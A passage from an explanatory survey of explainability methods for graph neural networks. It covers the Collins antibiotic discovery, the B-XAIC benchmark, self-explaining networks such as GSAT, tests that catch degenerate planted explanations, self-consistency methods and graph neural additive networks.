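Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues looked for antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium with strains that resist many drugs. They reported the results in *Nature* as *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. Wong and Collins (2023) summarise the paper in *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*.

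The team produced its own training data by testing whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the bacteria from growing, and whether it killed human liver cancer cells, muscle cells or lung cells. They trained GNNs on each set of results and used the networks to score about 12 million compounds. They kept only those with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a novel structure and good prospects as a medicine.

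| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested to produce the training data | 39,312 |
| Scored by the networks | 12,076,365 |
| Left after filtering | 3,646 |
| Searched for an explanation | 380 |
| Studied in detail | 2 |
| Reported as effective in mice | 1 |

The team searched the 380 compounds for rationales, substructures that account for a large part of the network's score. Their method is a tree search like SubgraphX's, but it uses a simpler score for each fragment than a Shapley value. According to the documentation of Chemprop, the software they used, this score is the property the network predicts for the fragment alone. The user sets a rationale's minimum prediction and maximum number of atoms.

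The team tested compounds from this group and found that their approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries. They then focused on one rationale that two of the compounds shared. Both worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA (methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*), and one also reduced MRSA in two mouse models, including a hard-to-treat thigh infection.

The compounds disrupt the pH gradient across the bacterial membrane. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong calls the evidence for this "pretty strong" and says that the compounds do not substantially damage human membranes. The networks did not help identify this mechanism, because they take only chemical structures as input and do not predict how a compound works.

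### What the experiments confirmed

The experiments confirmed that compounds containing the substructure kill bacteria, and that the whole procedure is a good way to find such compounds. Lynn Silver, an outside expert quoted in the briefing, judged that the system may well improve the odds of finding new antibacterial classes over random screening. But the experiments didn't test whether the network relied on the substructure.

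Wong made a stronger claim in MDedge's *How New MRSA Antibiotic Cracked AI's Black Box*, saying that the method can pinpoint which substructure is "causative instead of just correlated with high antibiotic activity". This conflates what makes the compound kill bacteria with what makes the network give it a high score. A search that only queries the network can at best identify the latter. If the network has learned a coincidental pattern from the training data, the search will return that pattern.

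The laboratory results can't settle the second question either. If the network gave the two compounds high scores because of some other feature they share, such as their size or a particular atom outside the rationale, they would still kill bacteria. If the network did rely on the substructure but was wrong about its effect, the compounds would fail in the laboratory even though the explanation was faithful. Even if compounds with a rationale succeed more often than other high-scoring compounds, that shows only that the rationale is a useful guide to chemistry, not that the network relied on it.

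To find out whether the substructure causes the antibacterial activity, chemists have to alter it and measure whether the activity disappears. Testing whether it causes the high score takes only seconds, because researchers just alter the substructure in the input and run the network again.

The search provides part of this second test, because a rationale must score highly by itself. The rationale is therefore sufficient in the same sense as an explanation with a good Fid−, with the same problem that a loose fragment is unlike the whole compounds in the training data. It may still be unnecessary, as edge A is in the two-neighbour example.

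This matters little to someone who only wants a new antibiotic, since the compounds work whatever the reason for their scores. It matters more for the next step Wong described to MDedge, using the substructures as starting points for designing new molecules. If the network was responding to something outside the rationale, it may score the new designs badly or, worse, score them highly for a reason unrelated to their activity.

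### Molecules labelled by a rule

*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) introduced a network designed to be interpretable. The paper first tested it on B-XAIC because, as it notes, real molecular datasets label whole molecules rather than atoms.

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) assigns new labels, computed from molecular structure, to 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. The rule that produces each label also identifies the atoms and bonds that determine it. In MUTAG, nobody can be sure which atoms make a compound mutagenic, because that label comes from an experiment and may depend on more than the NO₂ group.

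There are seven yes-or-no tasks. The table includes F1 scores for a GIN, the most accurate network overall. F1 combines the share of the network's predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class's members it finds. Each score in the table is the unweighted average for the yes and no classes.

| Answer is yes if the molecule has | Share of yes | F1 of the GIN |
|---|---|---|
| a boron atom | 2.2% | 99.5% |
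| a phosphorus atom | 13.2% | 99.9% |
| a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) | 55.9% | 99.9% |
| an indole, a six-atom ring fused to a five-atom ring | 36.8% | 98.2% |
| a PAINS pattern | 32.9% | 91.9% |
| more than four rings | 30.1% | 99.5% |
| a ring of more than six atoms | 5.7% | 70.0% |

PAINS patterns are 480 substructures that chemists associate with false positives in drug screening, so this task has practical uses. The other tasks are deliberately simple. Proszewska and colleagues describe the benchmark as a unit test, because an explainer that can't recover an obvious rule isn't ready for harder problems.

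The GIN's reported F1 exceeds 92% on every task, but this score weights each class by its size. For large rings, a network that always predicted "no" would score 91.6%, and the GIN scored 93.0%. The GIN is therefore not very accurate on that task, and poor explanations there may be due to the network rather than the explainer.

### The two tests

A molecule without boron has no atom that should stand out, so its correct explanation is empty. An AUC can't be computed without relevant atoms to rank, so Proszewska and colleagues instead check whether any atom's score is an outlier. They find the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and count a score as an outlier if it lies outside them by more than 1.5 times the gap between them. If the quartiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the limits are −0.1 and 0.7, and a single atom with a score of 0.8 makes the whole molecule fail.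 The null score is the share of molecules that pass.

For a molecule that contains the pattern, the AUC measures whether the relevant atoms rank above the others. Both tests also cover bonds, except in the three tasks that depend on a single kind of atom.

Both tests have weaknesses. An explainer that scored a third of the atoms 1 and the rest 0 would pass the null test, because the quartiles would be 0 and 1 and the limits −1.5 and 2.5. This may help SubgraphX, which returns a subgraph rather than graded scores. The null test also assumes that a network responds evenly to all the atoms in a molecule without the pattern, but a network trained to detect indoles may well respond to a six-atom ring alone. A faithful explainer would highlight that ring and fail the test.

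The AUC penalises explainers that mark only one of several redundant atoms. In a molecule with two chlorine atoms, as in the two-neighbour example, either one is enough for a yes, but B-XAIC counts both as relevant. An explainer that gave one chlorine a 1 and every other atom a 0 would therefore get an AUC of only 0.75.

### Which explainers failed

The table shows results for the GIN, averaged over the tasks. A perfect score on either test is 1. PGMExplainer fits a statistical model of how the prediction depends on the nodes. FastDnX trains a simpler network to imitate the original, then explains that simpler network.

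| Explainer | Atoms, null | Atoms, AUC | Bonds, null | Bonds, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | – | – |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | – | – |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | 0.64 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Input×Gradient | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| FastDnX | 0.12 | 0.69 | – | – |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.02 | 0.72 |

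No explainer did well on every test. Integrated Gradients was among the best at finding a pattern when a molecule contained it, but it also highlighted at least one atom in about six of ten molecules without the pattern. On PAINS, it passed the null test for only 7% of molecules. A chemist could not tell from its explanation alone whether the highlighted atoms meant anything.

PGExplainer had the highest AUC of any method for bonds, but it also made at least one bond stand out in 98% of the molecules where none should. Its training penalises large explanations, so its mask network probably learns to favour a few bonds regardless of the molecule.

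GNNExplainer's null score of 0.68 is hard to interpret because, by a rough calculation, random scores from a normal distribution would pass about two times in three on a molecule of 35 atoms, which is close to the average size. The score also depends heavily on the margin that sets the pass mark. It falls to 0.36 with a margin of 1 instead of 1.5, and rises to 0.98 with a margin of 3. The order of the explainers is fairly stable under these changes, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any single figure.

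A method's results for atoms can also conflict with its results for bonds. Deconvolution, another gradient method, passed the null test on 79% of molecules when it scored atoms, but on about 39% when it scored bonds.

### Whether the network uses the rule

Blaming the explainers for these failures means assuming that an accurate network uses the intended rule. If the network uses something else, a faithful explainer will mark other atoms and score lower, as with the planted motifs. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee the assumption, but they tested it in several ways.

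One check replaced the relevant atoms with carbon and tested whether the network's prediction stayed positive. Another computed the atoms' exact Shapley values by running the trained GIN on every subset of atoms, for up to 100 small molecules per task. Exact values have no sampling error, so if they rank the relevant atoms poorly, the cause must be the network or its behaviour on the fragments left after atoms are deleted.

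| Task | F1 on original molecules | F1 after replacement with carbon | Mean AUC of exact Shapley values | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9% | 0.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halogens | 100.0% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Indole | 99.3% | 8.6% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| PAINS | 94.0% | 39.6% | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Large rings | – | – | 0.76 | 0.54 |

For single atoms and indoles, the assumption is well supported. The network also recognised these patterns almost perfectly in molecules from another database and in random combinations of atoms that no chemist could make. If an explainer misses one of these patterns, the error is therefore very probably in the explainer, not the network.

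For PAINS and large rings, the assumption is much less well supported. The network still recognised many PAINS molecules after the pattern's atoms were replaced with carbon, so it must use either the remaining shape or other parts of the molecule. In one molecule the AUC was 0.10, so the network's answer depended mostly on atoms outside the pattern. The 14 explainers that score atoms had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.79 on PAINS and between 0.40 and 0.77 on large rings. The best of them did about as well as the exact Shapley values, though on larger molecules. Many of the explanations that score poorly on these two tasks may accurately describe a network that didn't learn the rule.

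Proszewska and colleagues also repeated the explainer tests using only molecules that the network had classified correctly, and the results barely changed. This rules out wrong predictions as the cause of the low scores, but it doesn't show that the network classified those molecules correctly for the intended reason.

More accurate networks tended to have better explanations when the pattern was hard to learn. Across the trained networks, the correlation between F1 and the average of the two atom scores was 0.80 for indoles and 0.93 for counting rings. It was near zero for single atoms, where most of the networks were almost perfect and so differed little. By contrast, *A Framework for Evaluating Explainable AI in Antimicrobial Drug Discovery* reports that predictive performance does not correlate with explanation quality. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because it grades explanations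 by whether they are valid chemical reasoning, which is closer to plausibility.

With B-XAIC, researchers can avoid the assumption by explaining the rule instead of a trained network. The rule can be applied to any subset of a molecule's atoms, so they can calculate its exact Shapley values and interactions and compare an explainer's output with them. For a molecule with a single indole, the only interaction is among all nine of the indole's atoms, because the rule returns no if any of them is missing. A method that considers at most pairs of atoms has to spread this interaction over 36 pairs, none of which has any effect by itself. Plausibility and faithfulness coincide in this test because the rule is the model, but a good result doesn't guarantee that the explainer will work on a network whose rule is unknown.

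## Networks that select a subgraph before they predict

A self-explaining network has two parts. An extractor e selects a subgraph of the input graph G, and a classifier g predicts from that subgraph:

f(G) = g(e(G))

The selected subgraph is also the explanation, so there is no need to search for one after training. The explanation may still be unfaithful, even though it is the classifier's input. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several of these networks with different measures of faithfulness and found limitations in both the networks and the measures. Later work traced part of the problem to the extractor, which has access to the whole graph when it selects the subgraph.

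### How GSAT selects edges

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), a widely used design for predictions about whole graphs. A GNN first computes a vector for every node. For each edge, a small neural network uses the vectors of the edge's two nodes to compute a probability p of keeping the edge. During training, GSAT randomly keeps or drops each edge according to p, using the same kind of smooth approximation as PGExplainer so that gradient descent can adjust p. The GNN then runs again on the thinned graph, and a final layer predicts the label.

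The loss is the usual prediction error plus a penalty for each edge:

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The constant r is 0.7 by default. The penalty is then zero for an edge with p = 0.7, 0.36 for an edge that GSAT always keeps (p = 1), and 1.20 for an edge that it always drops (p = 0). With the penalty alone, every edge would end up at p = 0.7, and GSAT would drop each one 30% of the time. Dropping an edge that the classifier needs makes the prediction worse, so training pushes that edge's p towards 1. Other edges stay near 0.7.

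In GSAT, a score of 0.7 provides no evidence that an edge matters. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest scores.

Miao and colleagues derived the penalty from the information bottleneck, the principle that a network should keep as little information about its input as it can while still predicting the label. The penalty is an upper bound on how much information about the graph survives the random thinning. GSAT doesn't need to limit the explanation's size or require it to be connected, so it can mark several separate parts of a graph. In one test, the class depended on whether a graph contained two or three house-shaped subgraphs, and GSAT marked all of them.

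In the two-neighbour example, if the network is fixed, r is 0.7 and the penalty has a weight of 1, GSAT's loss is lowest when the redundant edges A and B both have a p of about 0.84. GNNExplainer's objective left a tie between A and B, whereas GSAT's has a single solution that treats them equally. But a user who shows only edges with a p above 0.9, a cut-off that later researchers used for GSAT, would see neither.

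Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with post-hoc explainers on how well each method's edge scores matched the planted or chemically expected subgraph. All the methods in the table used a GIN.

| Method | AUC, BA-2Motifs | AUC, mutagenic molecules | AUC, handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| PGExplainer | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| GSAT | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

GSAT lost almost no accuracy, and on the digits it reached 96.2%, compared with 95.7% for a plain GIN. Removing the random sampling made the explanations worse than removing the penalty did.

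Miao and colleagues attribute the post-hoc methods' poor results to fitting the explainer to a network that has already learned from whole graphs. On the mutagenic molecules, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first five to ten rounds of training, then got worse while their loss continued to fall. Without the correct explanations to compare against, a user wouldn't know when to stop training. GSAT trains its classifier on thinned graphs from the start, so these graphs are much closer to what it was trained on.

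### Why the guarantee fails

The argument for built-in faithfulness is that nothing outside the selected subgraph can affect the classifier. This is only roughly true for GSAT, because implementations typically use the scores directly as edge weights after training, so an edge with a score of 0.7 still carries messages at 70% strength.

Even with a strict selection, the rest of the graph can affect the prediction by changing which subgraph the extractor selects. The choice itself can give the classifier information about the label. For example, if an extractor always selected a comma for negative sentences and a full stop for positive ones, the classifier could label every sentence correctly from the punctuation alone.

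Miao and colleagues do offer a proof of what they call guaranteed interpretability. They assume that every graph contains a subgraph S* that determines the label Y, apart from random noise, through an invertible function. Invertible means that one could also work back from the label to the subgraph, so each class must have its own single pattern. Under these assumptions, selecting S* maximises

I(S; Y) − β I(S; G)

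for any β between 0 and 1, where I is mutual information and S is the selected subgraph.

The proof shows that S* is an optimal solution, but not that it is the only one. Suppose there is no noise. A selected subgraph cannot carry more information about the label than about the graph it came from, so the objective cannot exceed (1 − β)H(Y), where H(Y) is the entropy of the label. Selecting S* reaches this maximum, but so does selecting the comma for one class and the full stop for the other, because that choice also matches the label exactly and carries no other information about the graph.

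### Red, blue, green and violet nodes

Azzolin and colleagues formalized this loophole as a theorem in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. Their main example is an artificial dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains up to 100 red and blue nodes with random links between them, plus one green and one violet node, both unlinked. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes are the same in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

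Now consider the following network:

- The extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node if there are more blue ones.
- The classifier outputs 0 if it receives the green node, 1 if it receives the violet node, and 0.5 for anything else.

For a graph with 40 red and 60 blue nodes, the extractor selects the violet node and the classifier outputs 1. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation for every positive graph is the violet node, so a user would conclude that violet nodes cause positive predictions. The explanation includes none of the nodes that the extractor counted.

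Swapping green and violet in both parts produces a second network with the same predictions and the opposite explanations. Two equally accurate networks can therefore give the same explanation for opposite predictions.

Azzolin and colleagues call these explanations degenerate. They define an anchor set as a set of single nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. Their theorem has four conditions:

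- The label depends only on the graph, with no randomness.
- An anchor set exists.
- The extractor is hard, meaning that it gives selected nodes a score of 1 and all others the same baseline score, which is r for GSAT and 0 for some other designs.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

Then an extractor that selects one anchor node according to the label and a classifier that predicts the label from that node can together reach the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem covers GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

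The proof for GSAT uses a version with scores on nodes instead of edges. The prediction error is zero because the classifier is always right. Every unselected node has a score of r and adds nothing to the loss, so the total loss is log(1/r) from the one selected node, or 0.36 at r = 0.7. No explanation can have a lower loss, since it must contain at least one node. An explanation that marked all 100 red and blue nodes would have 100 times the loss. SMGNN penalises the average score instead, with the same result.

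For RBGV, the extractor couldn't be an ordinary message-passing network. The green and violet nodes have no links, so no messages reach them and their scores couldn't depend on the colour counts. The theorem allows other kinds of extractor, and in the experiments Azzolin and colleagues used GNNs in which every layer also gives each node a sum over the whole graph. In a connected graph, an ordinary extractor with enough layers could pass the information along the edges.

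Real datasets also rarely have a fixed node in every graph. An extension of the theorem replaces the anchor nodes with small subgraphs. Each class has its own group of subgraphs, the groups don't overlap, and every graph must contain at least one subgraph from its class's group. These subgraphs can still be useless for predicting the label, because a graph may also contain subgraphs from other groups. If none of them is larger than the true explanation, selecting the smallest available one gives a loss at least as low as selecting the true explanation. Penalties that favour short explanations can therefore favour a meaningless code over a longer explanation that shows the evidence.

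### Misleading explanations planted on purpose

To test whether real networks can behave this way, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR networks to give uninformative explanations while still predicting the label. DIR falls outside the theorem because it always selects a fixed share of the nodes.

The planted explanations differed across the four datasets. They were the green and violet nodes for RBGV, background pixels for handwritten digits, and hydrogen or carbon atoms for the 4,337 mutagenicity molecules. For SST2P, a dataset of sentences, they were the one comma and one full stop that Azzolin and colleagues had added to each sentence as separate nodes.

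The F1 score in the table measures how well the network's explanations match the planted ones, on graphs that the network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, planted explanations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| RBGV | DIR | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
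| Digits | DIR | 41.8% | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 89.9% | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| Molecules | DIR | 76.1% | 77.5% | 92.6% |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 79.2% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 82.6% | 97.2% |
| SST2P | DIR | 84.3% | 82.3% | 95.8% |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.1% | 82.8% | 59.2% |

Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. DIR's accuracy on the digits more than doubled, which suggests that a code can be easier to learn than a useful selection. The one clear failure was SMGNN on SST2P, where the test sentences differ from the training sentences. On validation sentences that resemble the training data, the F1 was 96.5%.

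A company that controls the training could therefore hide its use of a protected attribute such as ethnicity behind a harmless explanation. Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks whose explanations closely matched what people expect, although the networks also relied on attributes that the explanations left out. Miao and colleagues evaluated GSAT's explanations by how well they matched the expected answer, which can't rule out this kind of hidden reliance.

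### How many tests miss them

Because these explanations are known to be unfaithful, they are a good test of faithfulness scores. An explanation fails a sufficiency score if any allowed change outside it alters the prediction, and it fails a necessity score if some change to it leaves the prediction the same. Azzolin and colleagues allowed 50 attempts per graph to find such a change for each score. Under an ideal score, every planted explanation would fail. The table shows the share that failed each score for GSAT.

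| Score | RBGV | Digits | Molecules | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Fid+ | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Robust Fid− | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Replacing the complement with another graph's | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 50% | 95% | 68% | 37% |
| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Some scores did even worse on other networks. For SMGNN on RBGV, robust Fid− and the replacement test rejected none of the explanations.

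In the RBGV example, removing edges never changes the number of red or blue nodes, so a test that only removes edges can't detect the code. Fid− deletes everything outside the explanation, which leaves no red or blue nodes. The extractor selects green when there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, so it selects green when both counts are zero. Fid− therefore catches a violet explanation but misses a green one.

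EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, was Azzolin and colleagues' solution. For an explanation R of a graph G, it considers every graph G′ that contains R and is itself part of G, runs the whole network on it, and records the largest change in the output:

EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))) over all R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here d is a distance between outputs. If the graph has 60 red and 40 blue nodes and the explanation is the green node, one of these graphs contains the green node, the violet node and the 40 blue nodes. On that graph the extractor selects the violet node and the prediction changes, so EST rejects the explanation.

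There are too many such graphs to try them all, so EST samples them and can miss the decisive one. Suppose a test kept each red and blue node with probability one half. For a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, about 1.8% of the samples would contain more blue nodes than red, so a set of 50 samples would include at least one of these about 60% of the time. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, it would almost never include one. More samples raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other scores levelled off near 17% or didn't improve.

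A test that rejected everything would also score perfectly on this benchmark, so Azzolin and colleagues checked EST on explanations that did contain all the relevant information. EST accepted them, but counterfactual fidelity and the replacement test wrongly rejected them.

EST has two other limitations. Some of the graphs it tries are out-of-distribution, so it may reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceptive explanation. EST also measures only sufficiency, so an explanation that includes the whole graph always passes.

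They left necessity out because it doesn't help with this failure. Deleting the violet node can change the classifier's output, which makes the node look necessary, but the classifier relies on it only as a signal from the extractor.

### The same failure without manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the networks normally, with settings that encouraged short explanations. The table shows the share of explanations that EST and Fid− rejected and what the explanations typically highlighted.

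| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | EST | Fid− | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | 70% | 28% | green and violet nodes |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | 54% | green and violet nodes |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | 1% | the digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 100% | 69% | background pixels |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 65% | 51% | single atoms |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75% | 62% | single atoms |
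| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | the whole sentence |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | 50% | 38% | punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4% | 2% | emotional words |

Degenerate explanations can thus arise by accident, but they don't always. GSAT selected the digits, and SMGNN selected the emotional words. The theorem shows only that a code is among the best solutions. Training may end at a different one, and users can't directly control which solution it reaches.

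The results for DIR on RBGV are the least surprising. Azzolin and colleagues limited DIR to 1% of the nodes, about one per graph, and a single node can't show which colour is more common, so an accurate network had to use a code. The digits are stronger evidence, because the digit itself would have been a good explanation and SMGNN still highlighted the background. For the molecules, some of the rejections may be false alarms caused by out-of-distribution fragments.

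Researchers working on text models met the same problem earlier, and several of their remedies add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from whatever the extractor left out. If the classifier succeeds, the extractor has omitted useful evidence and is penalized. DIR includes something similar and still produced degenerate explanations. This remedy also encourages the extractor to include anything that correlates with the label, which makes the explanations larger. GSAT uses one shared GNN for both of its parts, which other researchers had proposed as a safeguard, but EST still rejected 59% of its explanations on RBGV.

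Self-explaining networks that use prototypes, which are learned examples of each class, have a related weakness. When Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the prototypes weighted most heavily for a class in two such networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, the predictions changed very little (*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*). They designed both the test and a competing network that passes it, but their result agrees with Proszewska and Siddharth's finding that randomly altering learned prototypes often had little effect on explanations.

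### Explanations with too many edges

A strong penalty on size can lead to codes, while a weak one can make explanations inconsistent. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) investigated why networks that differ only in their random seed explain the same graph differently. They attribute this to redundancy. When the penalty is weak, the extractor can give high scores to irrelevant edges with little increase in the loss, and these edges differ between training runs.

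Choosing a stronger penalty is difficult because developers usually choose settings by validation accuracy, which a few extra edges may not reduce. Graphs also vary, so a penalty that suits one may be too weak for another. Tai and colleagues concluded that redundancy is difficult to eliminate and proposed combining the explanations of several networks, so that edges that only one network selects count for less. Using five networks takes about five times as much computation as using one. The combined explanation also describes the group and may not accurately describe any single network.

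### Feeding the explanation back in

Another way to detect unreliable edges uses only one network. If the selected subgraph contains the evidence for the prediction, the network should select the same subgraph again when run on it alone. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, call this self-consistency and find that existing networks often lack it. On datasets with known answers, the edges whose scores changed on the second pass were mostly irrelevant.

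Self-consistency implies sufficiency. If e(e(G)) = e(G), the classifier receives the same input both times, so the prediction from the explanation alone must equal the original prediction. The converse doesn't hold in general, because two different subgraphs can lead to the same prediction. The paper's project page nevertheless gives the implication in that direction, from an unchanged prediction to an unchanged explanation.

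Tai and colleagues use self-consistency as a training goal. They train a network normally, then freeze the GNN that computes the node vectors and fine-tune the rest with an extra loss that measures the difference between the first and second explanations. On BENZENE, a set of molecules with known answers, this raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.90 for SMGNN and from 0.91 to 0.93 for GSAT.

The goal also has a trivial solution: keeping everything. A graph attention network fine-tuned with no penalty on size did this. On the mutagenicity molecules, its average edge score rose from 89% to 99.99%, so the explanation was practically the whole molecule. Its predictions from the explanation then always matched the original predictions, but its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.82. With a size penalty, the average score was about 10% and the AUC was 0.98.

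Self-consistency does not rule out a code either. Suppose the RBGV extractor has one more rule, that if there are no red or blue nodes, it selects whichever of the green and violet nodes is present. Given either of those nodes alone, it now returns that node. The network is perfectly self-consistent and has a perfect Fid−, yet its explanations are as meaningless as before. EST could still detect this, because it also tests graphs that keep some of the red and blue nodes.

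Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace the inconsistency to message passing. An edge's score depends on the vectors of its two nodes, which depend on messages from the surrounding graph. In the second pass, the first explanation has weakened many of those messages, so the vectors and the scores change.

This doesn't explain why important edges stay stable. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to classify some edges as relevant and others as irrelevant regardless of their surroundings, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings. When they strengthened SMGNN's size penalty on BA-2Motifs, the scores of important edges also began to vary with their surroundings, and accuracy eventually fell from at least 95% to 81%. They say their hypothesis fits these observations but isn't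 a causal proof.

Their remedy, Self-Denoising, needs no training. It lowers each edge's score m according to how much the score changed between the two passes, Δ:

new score = max(0, (1 − ηΔ) m)

The constant η sets the strength of the adjustment, and values of 0.5 or 1 usually work. Suppose η is 1, one edge scores 0.8 in both passes, and another scores 0.9 in the first pass and 0.4 in the second. The first edge's adjusted score is still 0.8 and the second's is 0.45, so the first edge now ranks higher.

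When the networks used GIN layers, Self-Denoising raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, with only 4–6% more computation. Many of the gains were small because the scores were already high. GSAT's AUC on the mutagenicity molecules, for example, rose from 0.990 to 0.991. Combining Self-Denoising with the five-network method improved the results further. Fine-tuning for self-consistency often did better than Self-Denoising, but it changes the network.

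The evidence that Self-Denoising makes explanations more faithful is weaker. AUC measures agreement with the known answers, and the results on Fid− were mixed. Tai and colleagues argue that Fid− is a poor test here because it favours explanations with many unnecessary edges and is distorted by out-of-distribution graphs. But the network made its prediction with the original scores, so the cleaned-up explanation is no longer the classifier's actual input, and it hides any removed edge that affected the prediction. Tai and colleagues also tried running the classifier on the new scores after briefly retraining it, which makes the explanation its input again. Accuracy rose in every case except one, where it was already 100%, but the explanations were then for a slightly different network.

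## One function per feature: graph neural additive networks

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it. A simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and users usually can't tell which. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data whose features have a clear meaning.

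The main objection to interpretable models is that they are often less accurate, as Kakkad and colleagues wrote about GNNs. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, tried to answer this objection with the graph neural additive network (GNAN), which people can draw as a set of curves. They reported that GNAN was as accurate as ordinary GNNs, though later tests are less favourable.

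### Shape functions and a distance function

GNAN extends the generalized additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1986. An additive model passes each feature through its own function and adds up the results:

ŷ = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d))

Here b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid for a yes-or-no prediction. Each f_k, called a shape function, has only one input, so a plot of it shows how much a given value of that feature adds to the score.

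GNAN learns one shape function per node feature and one further function, ρ, which sets how much a node counts at each shortest-path distance. All of these are small neural networks with a single input. The score of node i is

s_i = Σⱼ [ρ(1/(1 + d_ij)) / n_i(d_ij)] × Σ_k f_k(x_jk)

where d_ij is the distance between nodes i and j, n_i(d) is the number of nodes at distance d from i, and x_jk is feature k of node j. The input to ρ is 1 for the node itself, 1/2 for its neighbours and 1/3 for nodes two edges away. Dividing by n_i means that GNAN averages over the nodes at each distance, so a hundred distant nodes have no more combined weight than one. For a prediction about a whole graph, GNAN adds up the scores of all the nodes.

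### A worked example

Consider a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, with two features per node and a prediction about the whole graph. Suppose ρ gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at distances 0, 1 and 2, the bias is −4, and the shape functions have the values in the table.

| Node | f₁ | f₂ | Total weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.45 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1.45 | −1.45 |

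The total weight of a node is the sum of its weights in all three node scores. Node 1 has a weight of 1 in its own score, 0.25 in node 2's and 0.2 in node 3's. The weight in node 2's score is 0.25 because node 2's two neighbours share the 0.5. The contributions add up to 4.90. With the bias, the score is 0.90 and the output is 0.71.

The 4.90 also splits exactly by feature (1.45 from the first and 3.45 from the second) and by distance (3.00 from distance 0, 1.50 from distance 1 and 0.40 from distance 2). Unlike Shapley values, these splits don't require choosing what replaces a missing node.

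A node's contribution still differs from the effect of deleting the node. Deleting node 3 raises the total to 6.00, an increase of 1.10 rather than 1.45. Node 1 now gets the full weight of 0.5 in node 2's score and adds 0.75 more to it, but the total loses the 1.10 that nodes 1 and 2 added to node 3's score.

### Reading the Mutagenicity curves

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained GNAN on the same 4,337 molecules that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer used. Each feature records whether an atom is a particular element, so its shape function has only two relevant values, one for that element and one for any other. The whole model fits in a chart of elements against distances, where each cell shows the product of the element's shape function and ρ at that distance.

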